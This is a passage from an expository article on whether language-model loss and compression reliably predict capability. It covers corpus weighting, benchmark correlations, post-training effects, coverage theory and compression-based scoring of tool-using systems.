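The loss could still show whether a model has a skill with a small weight if all models learned skills in the same order. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed such an order in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suggested that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns them roughly from the most to the least frequently used.

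Number the skills in that order, and suppose that text calls for skill k with a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ k^(α+1). If every skill saves the same number of bits per use, a model that has learned the first n skills has an avoidable loss proportional to

Σ 1 ÷ k^(α+1), summed over all k greater than n, which is about 1 ÷ (α × n^α)

With an α of 0.1, learning ten times as many skills removes only about a fifth of the avoidable loss. The average loss falls smoothly, even though the model learns each skill suddenly, because the average covers a very large number of skills.

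If this account is right, a model's loss indicates how far down the list of skills it has got, and therefore whether it has a particular rare skill, even if that skill barely affects the loss. The choice of test corpus would then matter little for ranking models trained on the same text. But a model trained on much more mathematics would learn skills in a different order, so its loss on web pages could be misleading about its other skills.

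The account fits best in artificial settings. Networks trained on many small puzzles learned each one quite suddenly, with the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. For real text, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens that had similar effects on a network's parameters during training. Some groups looked like single skills, such as continuing a numbered list. But the loss on many tokens fell gradually, perhaps because predicting them depends on several skills at once. There is also no agreed list of skills to test the theory against.

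Results from other researchers are mixed. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes had nearly the same benchmark scores when they had the same loss, as expected if they learned in the same order. Magnusson and colleagues compared two Pythia models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model had a lower perplexity in every domain, but the smaller one was better at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of the vocabulary entries, depending on the source of the text. Most of these entries were rare, but the smaller model also did better on about a tenth of the common ones, including the word "I" in one collection. If the larger model had only learned more of the same list, it should have predicted these entries at least as well as the smaller one.

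The highest figure, 32.1%, came from tweets. The smaller model did better somewhat more often on tweets that an automatic method had classified as African American English than on those it had classified as white-aligned English. Lower average loss therefore doesn't guarantee equal progress for all groups of speakers.

### Setting the wrong text against the wrong task

Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between compression and benchmark scores when they matched each group of benchmarks with a suitable corpus. The correlations were much weaker in two deliberate mismatches, which compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, and scores for knowledge and common sense with compression of computer code.

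Smaller mismatches had smaller effects. MMLU's questions come largely from exams and textbooks, and the correlation between its scores and compression was −0.89 for web pages and −0.93 for textbooks. In another test, the models solved school mathematics problems by writing short programs. Their scores correlated better with compression of a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers than of either alone.

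These results make sense if each corpus gives some skills more weight than others, but they also weaken the claim that compression measures one general ability. If it did, any large and varied corpus should have worked about equally well. Choosing a corpus to suit a known benchmark is also risky, because with only 31 models and enough corpora to try, some corpus will fit well by chance. Huang and colleagues reply that they chose their main corpora by simple rules, such as taking recent papers from the mathematics section of an archive. They leave finding the best corpus for a given benchmark to future research.

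### Uneven progress across 546 domains

To see how training data affects the loss in different domains, Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different collection of text. The models had the same design and tokenizer, and each trained on about 150 billion tokens. The researchers first removed training documents that overlapped with the test, except for computer code.

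As training went from 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, the model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, got worse in 65 domains, and another model trained only on web pages got worse in 43. The other four models improved in almost every domain, but in a typical case the loss fell nearly twice as fast in the most improved domain as in the least improved one.

The most extreme result came from scientific papers. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from arXiv, an online archive, in one collection, but only 14 on academic papers in another collection that overlaps with it. The first figure is about eight times the perplexity of a model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The papers had been processed differently for the two collections, and the arXiv text contained many formatting commands, which C4's filters may have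 removed completely from its training data. Neither figure is a sound measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

Such extremes also show that the choice of averaging method determines how much each domain counts. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 14 in six domains and 391,171 in a seventh. The average of the seven perplexities is about 55,900, almost all of it from the seventh domain. Taking the exponential of the average loss instead gives about 60.

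The domains also disagreed about which benchmarks a model would do well on. These are the rank correlations between the six models' perplexities and their scores, where a negative number means that better prediction goes with a higher score:

| Text | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.77 | −0.78 |

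Choosing among these models by their perplexity on Wikipedia would tend to give better scores in science and worse ones in everyday situations. The signs in the table are only suggestive, however, and the exact figures mean little, because there were just six models and the benchmark rankings were unstable. When the researchers ranked the models by the same benchmark at two neighboring points in training, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.51.

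### The training data sets the exchange rate

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied with far more data how loss on one text relates to loss on another. They used over 6,000 saved copies of models and compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained on the same data, the points lay close to a curve that David Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed in 2024:

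L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two texts, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models with this training data could reach on them. The researchers fitted K and κ to the results. If K were 2, κ were 1, E_x were 2.0 and E_y were 3.0, a model with a loss of 2.8 on web pages would have a loss of 4.6 on the answers. Lowering its loss on web pages by 0.1 would lower its loss on the answers by 0.2.

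Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, its context window or the settings of the training method had almost no effect. The tokenizer usually had a small effect, as did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different type of network.

The effect is easy to see in three models based on Meta's Llama design, each with 417 million parameters and about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the researchers used only the uncopyrighted parts of The Pile. Lower is better in every column:

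| Training data | Average loss on five corpora | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Average loss on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

The first and third models predicted ordinary text equally well on average, but one was much better at predicting the answers to exam questions. The model trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on the five corpora but did worse on the benchmarks than the one trained on educational pages. Replacing Llama with Mamba changed the benchmark average by at most 0.16, while switching training collections changed it by up to 0.74.

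The last columns show loss on the right answer, not accuracy. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the answers followed the curve. Part of the large gap on MMLU could come from familiarity with the form of exam answers, which may be more common in educational pages.

This result helps explain why loss works as a measure of capability in some cases and fails in others. Different developers train their models on heavily overlapping text, so one curve can fit most of the models reasonably well. If a developer changes the training data, the model may move to another curve, and its loss on web pages would then no longer support the same forecast.

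### Working out a benchmark's weights

If a corpus is a weighting of skills, one can also start from a benchmark and ask which corpus has the same weighting. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, did this with 90 public models and pages from 9,841 websites. They assumed that a model's error on a benchmark follows

error = f(Σ θ_d × L_d + noise)

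where L_d is the model's loss on website d, θ_d is the weight of that website for the benchmark, and f is any function that rises with its input. If no weight is negative, one can rescale the weights to add up to 1 and use them as the shares of a corpus. Thrush and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the model with the lowest loss on that corpus also has the lowest expected error on the benchmark. For a benchmark with weights of 0.3 for web pages and 0.7 for mathematics, for example, model X from the start of this section would score 0.660 and model Y 0.596, so Y should do better.

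The researchers estimated the weights by comparing the models in pairs. A website got a high estimate if the model with the larger benchmark error usually ranked worse at predicting that website's pages. They then chose training text from the websites with the highest estimates first, taking each page once.

In tests on eight benchmarks with small models of 160 million parameters, the method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven ways of choosing text, compared with 3.75 for taking pages at random. A hand-designed filter did slightly better, at 1.375, but only when someone also selected the right language for each benchmark.

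In later experiments on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method gave clear improvements on raw web data and none on text that other researchers had already filtered heavily. Websites in the raw data had values from −0.07 to 0.32, while nearly all those in the filtered collection were between 0.29 and 0.33. So the choice of text matters a lot when the candidates are very different, and much less when they have all passed the same strict filter.

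The weights also predicted the ranking of models left out of the estimate. The predictions worked for models with unusual network designs, but models with unusual training data, such as code, many languages or text written by GPT-4, often ranked far from their predicted place. This agrees with the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

The estimate assumes that losses on different websites are independent, but a model that predicts one website well usually predicts others well too. A website may therefore get a high value only because it resembles the useful ones. The training experiments are better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers chose the text and measured what models learned from it.

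### How much is there to learn in a text?

Weighting text by its number of bytes gives a page of random keys the same weight as an equally long page of physics. Finzi and colleagues propose a way to distinguish them. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed computing time, and choose the one with the smallest expected total description length, which is the program's length plus its expected loss. The program's length is the *epiplexity* of the data, and its expected loss is the data's *time-bounded entropy*. A file of random keys has a large time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it as well as possible.

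Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. A simple method is to measure the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss on one corpus falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or one million bits. If the loss on another corpus falls in a straight line between the same values over 100,000 tokens, the area is 100,000 bits. Both models end with a loss of 3 bits per token, but the first has learned about ten times as much structure.

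In experiments with web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity, or structural information, and images had the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Structure was also only a tiny part of the total for text and chess.

A model can learn more useful things from text on which its loss is higher. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves before the final position or with the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, since the model had to work out the moves from their result, but it also raised their epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models that had learned from the position-first games were clearly better at judging who was ahead and about equally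 good at solving chess puzzles.

Epiplexity describes what a model can learn from a corpus with a given amount of computation, and is not a score for the finished model. Finzi and colleagues also stress that a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. The measure could help researchers avoid corpora full of noise, but they can't use it to decide how much chess should count compared with medicine.

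### Could any corpus be neutral?

The best-known attempt to settle on one text is the Hutter Prize, which uses a file of English Wikipedia. Mahoney chose Wikipedia because many people have checked its text and it covers a vast range of knowledge. He admits that the file is not ideal, because it contains formatting tags that are easy to compress, user IDs that are hard to compress, and links that readers never see. Some articles at the beginning are in alphabetical order, and the rest are in arbitrary order. He argues that most real sources have similar flaws, and that a program still has to model language to compress text mixed with other data.

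In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter estimates that about 75% of the file is clean text and the rest is tables, links and other artificial material. He argues that this material is also human knowledge because people made it, and that attempts to filter it out or use cleaner sources did not work better.

These replies show that a perfect score would require a good model of language, but small improvements can come from anywhere in the file. Saving 0.04 bits per byte on the artificial quarter lowers the overall score by 0.01, about as much as the first entry to win a prize gained on the one-gigabyte file. An encyclopedia also contains few conversations, plans or computer programs, so skill at these has little effect on the score.

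Hutter and Mahoney have practical reasons for leaving out other kinds of data. Hutter thinks that with video and sound, most of the work would go into modeling physics instead of thought. Mahoney expects that mixing data types would force contestants to build a separate model for each type. He accepts that text in many languages would encourage more general methods and might reward translation, but notes that a machine can pass the Turing test in one language. He chose English because it is the most widely used language on the internet and in Wikipedia, and admits he is biased. Hutter concedes that larger sources would be necessary if the file did not represent human knowledge well.

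Mixing many corpora makes the score less dependent on the peculiarities of any one source, but someone still has to choose each corpus's share. Even equal shares depend on how people have divided the text. Of the 546 domains in Paloma, 167 are academic fields from a single collection of papers and 100 are programming languages, because these sources came with detailed labels. Weighting every domain equally would give the collection of papers 31% of the total. The balance also depends on the unit used to measure shares. Most Hindi characters need three bytes each, so a Hindi translation of an English article takes up far more bytes, and equal numbers of articles would give Hindi much more weight in a score per byte.

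Scoring a model on a set of benchmarks also requires a choice of weights. A plain average of the 12 benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used would give knowledge 42% of the weight and coding 25%, while averaging by area would give each of the three areas a third. Having weights is therefore not a fair criticism of loss by itself. But people who build a benchmark usually choose its questions because they care about the answers, whereas the weights in a corpus come mostly from what people happened to write and publish.

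In theory, Solomonoff induction offers a weighting independent of human writing. But the weighting varies with the choice of programming language, and it favors short programs, which have no special connection to the tasks people want done.

If one model has a lower loss than another on every kind of text, it also has a lower loss on any mixture of them, so the comparison needs no weights. When Magnusson and colleagues compared Pythia models of three sizes, each larger model had a lower loss than the smaller ones in every domain, although some of the test text may have been in their training data. When models have different strengths, researchers can publish the loss on each kind of text and the share at which the ranking changes. For models X and Y that share is 83% web text, and readers can judge whether their own use falls above or below it.

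## Does loss still predict ability after further training and tool use?

Most of the evidence so far concerns base models, but people normally use models that have been through post-training, often with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations or worked solutions, still by next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

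### Why not measure the finished model's loss?

Post-training can make a model better at answering questions and worse at predicting text. Suppose 60% of the web pages that answer a certain question give the right answer, and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. A base model that assigns these probabilities to the two answers has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the answer, which is the lowest possible. If post-training raises the probability of the right answer to 0.99, the loss on the same pages rises to 2.67 bits, because the wrong answer now has a probability of only 0.01 but still appears on 40% of the pages.

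Post-training can also raise the loss by destroying knowledge. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 30 million parameters on mathematics, code and question answering. The models' perplexity on C4 web pages rose, and it rose more with larger training steps. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of lost knowledge. In a real assistant, a new style or a stronger preference for right answers could also raise the loss, and the loss alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

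A base model's loss has a clearer meaning, so researchers have tested whether it predicts how good the model will be after post-training.

### Fifty versions of one model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The versions differed in what they learned to predict, in their training text, or in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They then fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether the one with lower perplexity on the Pile also scored higher after fine-tuning.

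Perplexity did worse than tossing a coin. These are the shares of pairs in which each measure picked the better version:

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on passages removed from a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with documents, after five solved examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

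A classifier that combined five such measures was right in about 75% of pairs, and it was much more reliable when the two versions had very different scores.

A figure below 50% means that versions with lower perplexity tended to score worse, largely because of how the experiment was designed. Thirty-five of the versions came from combining seven training objectives with five learning rates. Some of the objectives trained the model to restore missing passages, which prepares it poorly for a next-token test but seems to help with later fine-tuning. The version with the worst perplexity of all 50 was trained only to restore passages, and it had the best score on common sense after fine-tuning.

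The learning rate had a similar effect. In the scores Zeng and colleagues list, the highest learning rate led to worse perplexity than the lowest for all seven objectives, but better results on all three kinds of task after fine-tuning.

Six of the versions provide a fairer test of ordinary pre-training. They were all trained on next-token prediction at the same learning rate and differed only in their mixture of text. The version with lower perplexity still did worse in 25 of the 45 comparisons between them, and one comparison was a tie. The version trained on the most varied mixture had the lowest perplexity but lost 14 of its 15 comparisons. The Pile is also a varied mixture, with many papers, books and programs, so this version's training text was probably more like the test text, while the tasks mostly concerned everyday situations and general knowledge. The six versions also scored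 nearly the same after fine-tuning, within 1.5 points of each other on every kind of task.

The list of scores seems to contain a few errors. One version scored 0.15 on questions answered from memory, while every other version scored above 34, and two pairs of versions have identical results in every column even though the versions in each pair were trained differently. These errors involve too few versions to explain the result. The experiment is strong evidence against using perplexity to compare models with different training objectives or learning rates, but much weaker evidence about models trained in the same way.

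### Can longer pre-training make a model worse?

Springer and colleagues compared published copies of the same model that differed only in how long they had been pre-trained. The model, OLMo-1B, has about a billion parameters. Between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, the base model kept improving on every benchmark they tried. They then fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a copy with half as much pre-training.

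The researchers think longer pre-training makes a network more sensitive to any change in its parameters. To test this, they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. With enough noise, more pre-training at first lowered the perplexity measured after the noise was added, and later raised it.

A simplified network shows how this can happen. It consists of two matrices of width d multiplied together, and it learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ². But the feature also gives noise another way to do damage. If the noise has variance γ², the error after adding noise changes by about

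2dγ²σ − σ²

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, but learning a feature of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. The network learns weak features last, so these increases in error appear late in training.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In OLMo-1B, it appeared after about 2.5 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the number of tokens per parameter, it would not appear in the larger model until about 17 trillion tokens.

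Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, suggest a different cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which lets the network settle into a solution where small changes to its parameters raise the loss more. The model SmolLM3-3B had a constant learning rate for most of its training. Its sensitivity to parameter changes stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply. The amount it forgot during fine-tuning rose at the same point. This explanation would also fit the results for the 50 versions in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, where higher learning rates led to worse perplexity but better results after fine-tuning.

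Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The falling learning rate is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, longer training still increased sensitivity even though every model finished with a learning rate of zero.

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, and RL may do less damage. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average score on six other benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left it almost unchanged. So how much ability a base model keeps after post-training depends on the method as well as the model, and the loss measured beforehand doesn't reflect the method.

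### Progress that base benchmarks miss

A base model can also seem to stop improving when it hasn't. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pre-training of a model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers regularly took a copy of the model, gave it a small amount of fine-tuning and tested it:

| Tokens of pre-training | Average score of the base model | Average score after fine-tuning |
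|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| 7 trillion | 60.8 | 66.8 |
| 8.1 trillion | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| 11.5 trillion | 65.2 | 72.9 |

The two averages cover different benchmarks, and the first two copies had twice as much fine-tuning as the last two, so only changes within each pair of rows are comparable. Someone who looked only at the base scores might have stopped training at 4.1 trillion tokens. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for 13 copies from earlier in training and 0.44 for 10 later ones.

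These base scores are benchmark averages, so the result is not direct evidence against loss. In both groups, ranking the same copies by how long they had been pre-trained gives a correlation of about 0.96 with their scores after fine-tuning. Loss normally keeps falling as pre-training continues, so it would probably have ranked the copies better than the benchmarks did.

The developers also measured how efficiently different models learn, which they call *learning aptitude*. They fitted the scores during fine-tuning to

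score = b + k × log₁₀(N ÷ N₀)

where N is the amount of fine-tuning data so far, N₀ is the amount at the first test, b is the score at that point, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Suppose one model has b = 50 and k = 4, and another has b = 46 and k = 8. The first model is ahead at the start, but they are level after a tenfold increase. To reach a score of 58, the first model needs 100 times the initial amount of data and the second needs only about 32 times. A single number such as loss cannot predict both b and k unless the two always rise and fall together.

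### From chess games to chess puzzles

The strongest evidence for loss comes from models that learned only chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, copied the usual stages of training on a small scale:

1. *Pre-training.* The models learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check.
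2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The models learned to solve puzzles by first writing out several possible continuations and then choosing one.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The models practiced on puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

The researchers pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They carried out RL on four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from copies with different amounts of pre-training. This gave 36 combinations. For each one, they fitted a line to the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt:

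score = R + B × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀)

C is the computation spent on RL, R is the score at a reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with lower loss on held-out games tended to have a higher R. The rank correlation was −0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL and −0.99 at the largest, so loss predicted scores more closely after a lot of RL than after a little. The gain B depended mostly on the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, so models with more pre-training also tended to improve faster.

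Shen and colleagues then trained a language model with a billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and saved 14 copies at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of training. The pattern was similar after fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Copies with a lower pre-training loss reached higher scores, and those with more pre-training improved faster.

Chess is a favorable setting for predicting ability from loss. All the models learned from the same kind of data, with the same network design and the same post-training, so the experiment left out most of the differences that made perplexity misleading in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues. The loss was also measured on human games, and predicting good players' moves takes much of the skill that puzzles require. In the mathematics experiment, all 14 copies came from a single training run. Their loss fell as training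 went on, so it is impossible to tell whether loss or training length was the better predictor.

The results were different when a model had several attempts at each puzzle. Pass@N is the share of puzzles for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. RL steadily raised pass@1, but in the larger models it hardly changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly. Additional pre-training often raised pass@16 more than RL did with the same amount of computation.

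To see why, Shen and colleagues looked at the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it moved some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. What RL can achieve seems to depend partly on whether the base model sometimes finds the right answer. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* supports this for mathematics, where base models with higher pass@N generally also had higher pass@N after RL.

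### An average and its tail

A theory by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explains why loss can be a good guide to these later results in some cases and a poor one in others. Let p(y) be the true probability of a reply y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The *coverage profile* is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y) ÷ q(y) is at least N, for a reply y drawn from the source

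Cov₁₆ is the share of the source's replies that the model makes at least 16 times less likely than the source does, so lower is better. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the source's probability and the model's. That average can be low even if a few replies have enormous ratios, but Cov_N counts those replies.

Suppose every problem in a collection has one correct reply, which the source always gives. An even model gives the correct reply a probability of 1/4 on every problem. A patchy model gives it a probability of almost 1 on 90% of the problems, but only 0.00005 on the rest.

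| | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in nats per reply | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| Cov₁₆ | 0% | 10% |
| pass@1 | 25% | 90% |
| pass@16 | 99% | 90% |

The patchy model has a lower loss and does much better with one attempt, but the even model does better with 16 attempts. The even model also has one advantage as a starting point for RL, because it will occasionally earn a reward on each problem, while the patchy model will almost never earn one on the hardest tenth of problems.

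Low loss does limit how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any N of at least e (about 2.7),

Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ ln(N ÷ e)

where KL is the KL divergence of a whole reply in nats. One way to derive the bound is as follows:

1. Let c be the share of the source's replies that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, which is Cov_N. Each has a log ratio of at least ln N, so together they add at least c × ln N to the KL divergence.
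2. The model may give the other replies more than their true probability, which reduces the KL divergence. But their true probability is already 1 − c, and the model cannot give them more than 1 in total. This limits the reduction to at most c.
3. The KL divergence is therefore at least c × (ln N − 1), which equals c × ln(N ÷ e). Dividing by the logarithm gives the bound.

The bound gets weaker as replies get longer, because the KL divergence of a reply is the sum over its tokens. For a model with an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the bound gives these limits on the share of replies that 1,000 samples might miss:

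| Length of the reply in tokens | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence in nats | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Upper limit on Cov₁₀₀₀ | 17% | 34% | 85% | 169% |

A limit above 100% rules nothing out. N would have to be about 10⁴⁴ to guarantee at most 10% for the longest reply.

Actual coverage can be much better than this guarantee. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a rare word, and none of the 1,000 texts in a training set does. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives the word a probability of zero, so the model's KL divergence is infinite. But it still covers the other 99.99% of texts. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves KL divergence, and at a rate that depends much less on text length.

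They also trained models on a reasoning task about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. The KL divergence kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Both measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N. For large N, coverage was the better predictor, and choosing the copy with the lowest KL divergence did not give the best pass@N. As the task got longer, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to its length, while coverage stayed about the same.

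Coverage is hard to use in practice because nobody knows the true probabilities of real text. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament instead. For each model and each rival, one counts the held-out texts to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the model does. The winner is the model whose highest count against any rival is lowest. This needs only the models' own probabilities, which researchers also use to calculate loss.

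The theory fits the chess results reasonably well. Puzzle solutions are only a few moves long, with four tokens per move, so a low loss per token may have been enough to ensure that the right moves were rarely missing. But coverage describes the probabilities before post-training, so it can't explain why fine-tuning damages some networks more than others, as Springer and colleagues found. The theory also assumes that the training data contains good replies to the relevant kind of problem, and Chen and colleagues note that the minimum conditions for RL to succeed are still unclear.

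### The same model with different tools

The even model in the example above solves 99% of the problems in 16 attempts only if something, such as a programmer's tests or a proof checker, can identify a correct answer. Without such a check, the model has to submit one answer and is right 25% of the time, even though its loss is the same.

An agent's performance also depends on its tools. A model that multiplies badly can use a calculator if it recognizes when a calculation is necessary and enters it correctly. A search engine can supply facts that the model never stored. On long tasks, an agent continues from its own earlier steps and has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. Measuring loss hardly tests this skill, because the model always continues text that a person wrote.

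Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose measuring the whole system, including the model and its tools, in bits. Suppose a sender wants a receiver to reproduce a result, such as the answer to a question. Both have the question, and the receiver also has the model and its tools. The score is the length of the message the sender still has to transmit, so a more capable system needs a shorter message. A tool's value is the average number of bits it saves.

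If only one exact text is acceptable, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If many results are acceptable, the sender tries up to N random seeds for the system and transmits the number of one that leads to an acceptable result, which takes log₂ N bits. If no seed works, the sender encodes a reference solution exactly. The sender uses one more bit to indicate which method the receiver should use.

Qin and Zhang tried this in several small experiments:

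| Task | Help added | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce Wikipedia text with every line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.88 bits per byte | 0.74 |
| Reproduce chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.83 bits per move | 6.55 |
| Fill in missing parts of proteins | A similar protein as a template | 200.7 bits per protein | 116.8 |
| Produce any protein that a program assigns to the right family | Feedback on missing features | 403.0 bits per protein | 27.6 |
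| Answer questions that combine several facts | Relevant documents | 24.5 bits per answer | 6.2 |

This score can detect progress long before a system starts to succeed. If a tool raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, the success rate stays close to zero, but the message gets 90 bits shorter. The score can also reveal mixed effects. Irrelevant documents shortened the message by an average of 3 bits per answer, but lengthened it for 24 of the 100 questions.

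The large saving on protein families is less informative than it looks, because a different fallback for failures would have changed it without any change to the system. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. With 32 seeds, a success takes 1 + log₂ 32 = 6 bits, and the reported averages then imply that a failure takes more than 1,000. The score is therefore mostly the failure rate multiplied by the number of bits the fallback takes.

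The score also depends on any uncounted information that the sender and receiver share. If they shared a database containing every answer, the messages would be almost empty. The Hutter Prize closes this loophole by counting the size of the program. In the question-answering experiment, the researchers supplied the relevant documents themselves, so the 18-bit saving reflects the value of those documents, not a search system's ability to find them.

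The amount of search and the strictness of the judge also affect message length. When the system had to reproduce the meaning of short stories but not their wording, trying 64 summaries instead of one shortened the average message from 292 to 128 bits. A stricter judge made the messages longer. Two systems can therefore be compared only with the same search budget and the same judge.

Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as exploratory, and none tested a complete agent on long tasks. Their method of sending seeds also requires the receiver to repeat the process exactly, including every tool response, which is impractical for an agent that works on live websites. The fallback needs a reference solution, so the method cannot give a complete score on a problem that nobody has solved.
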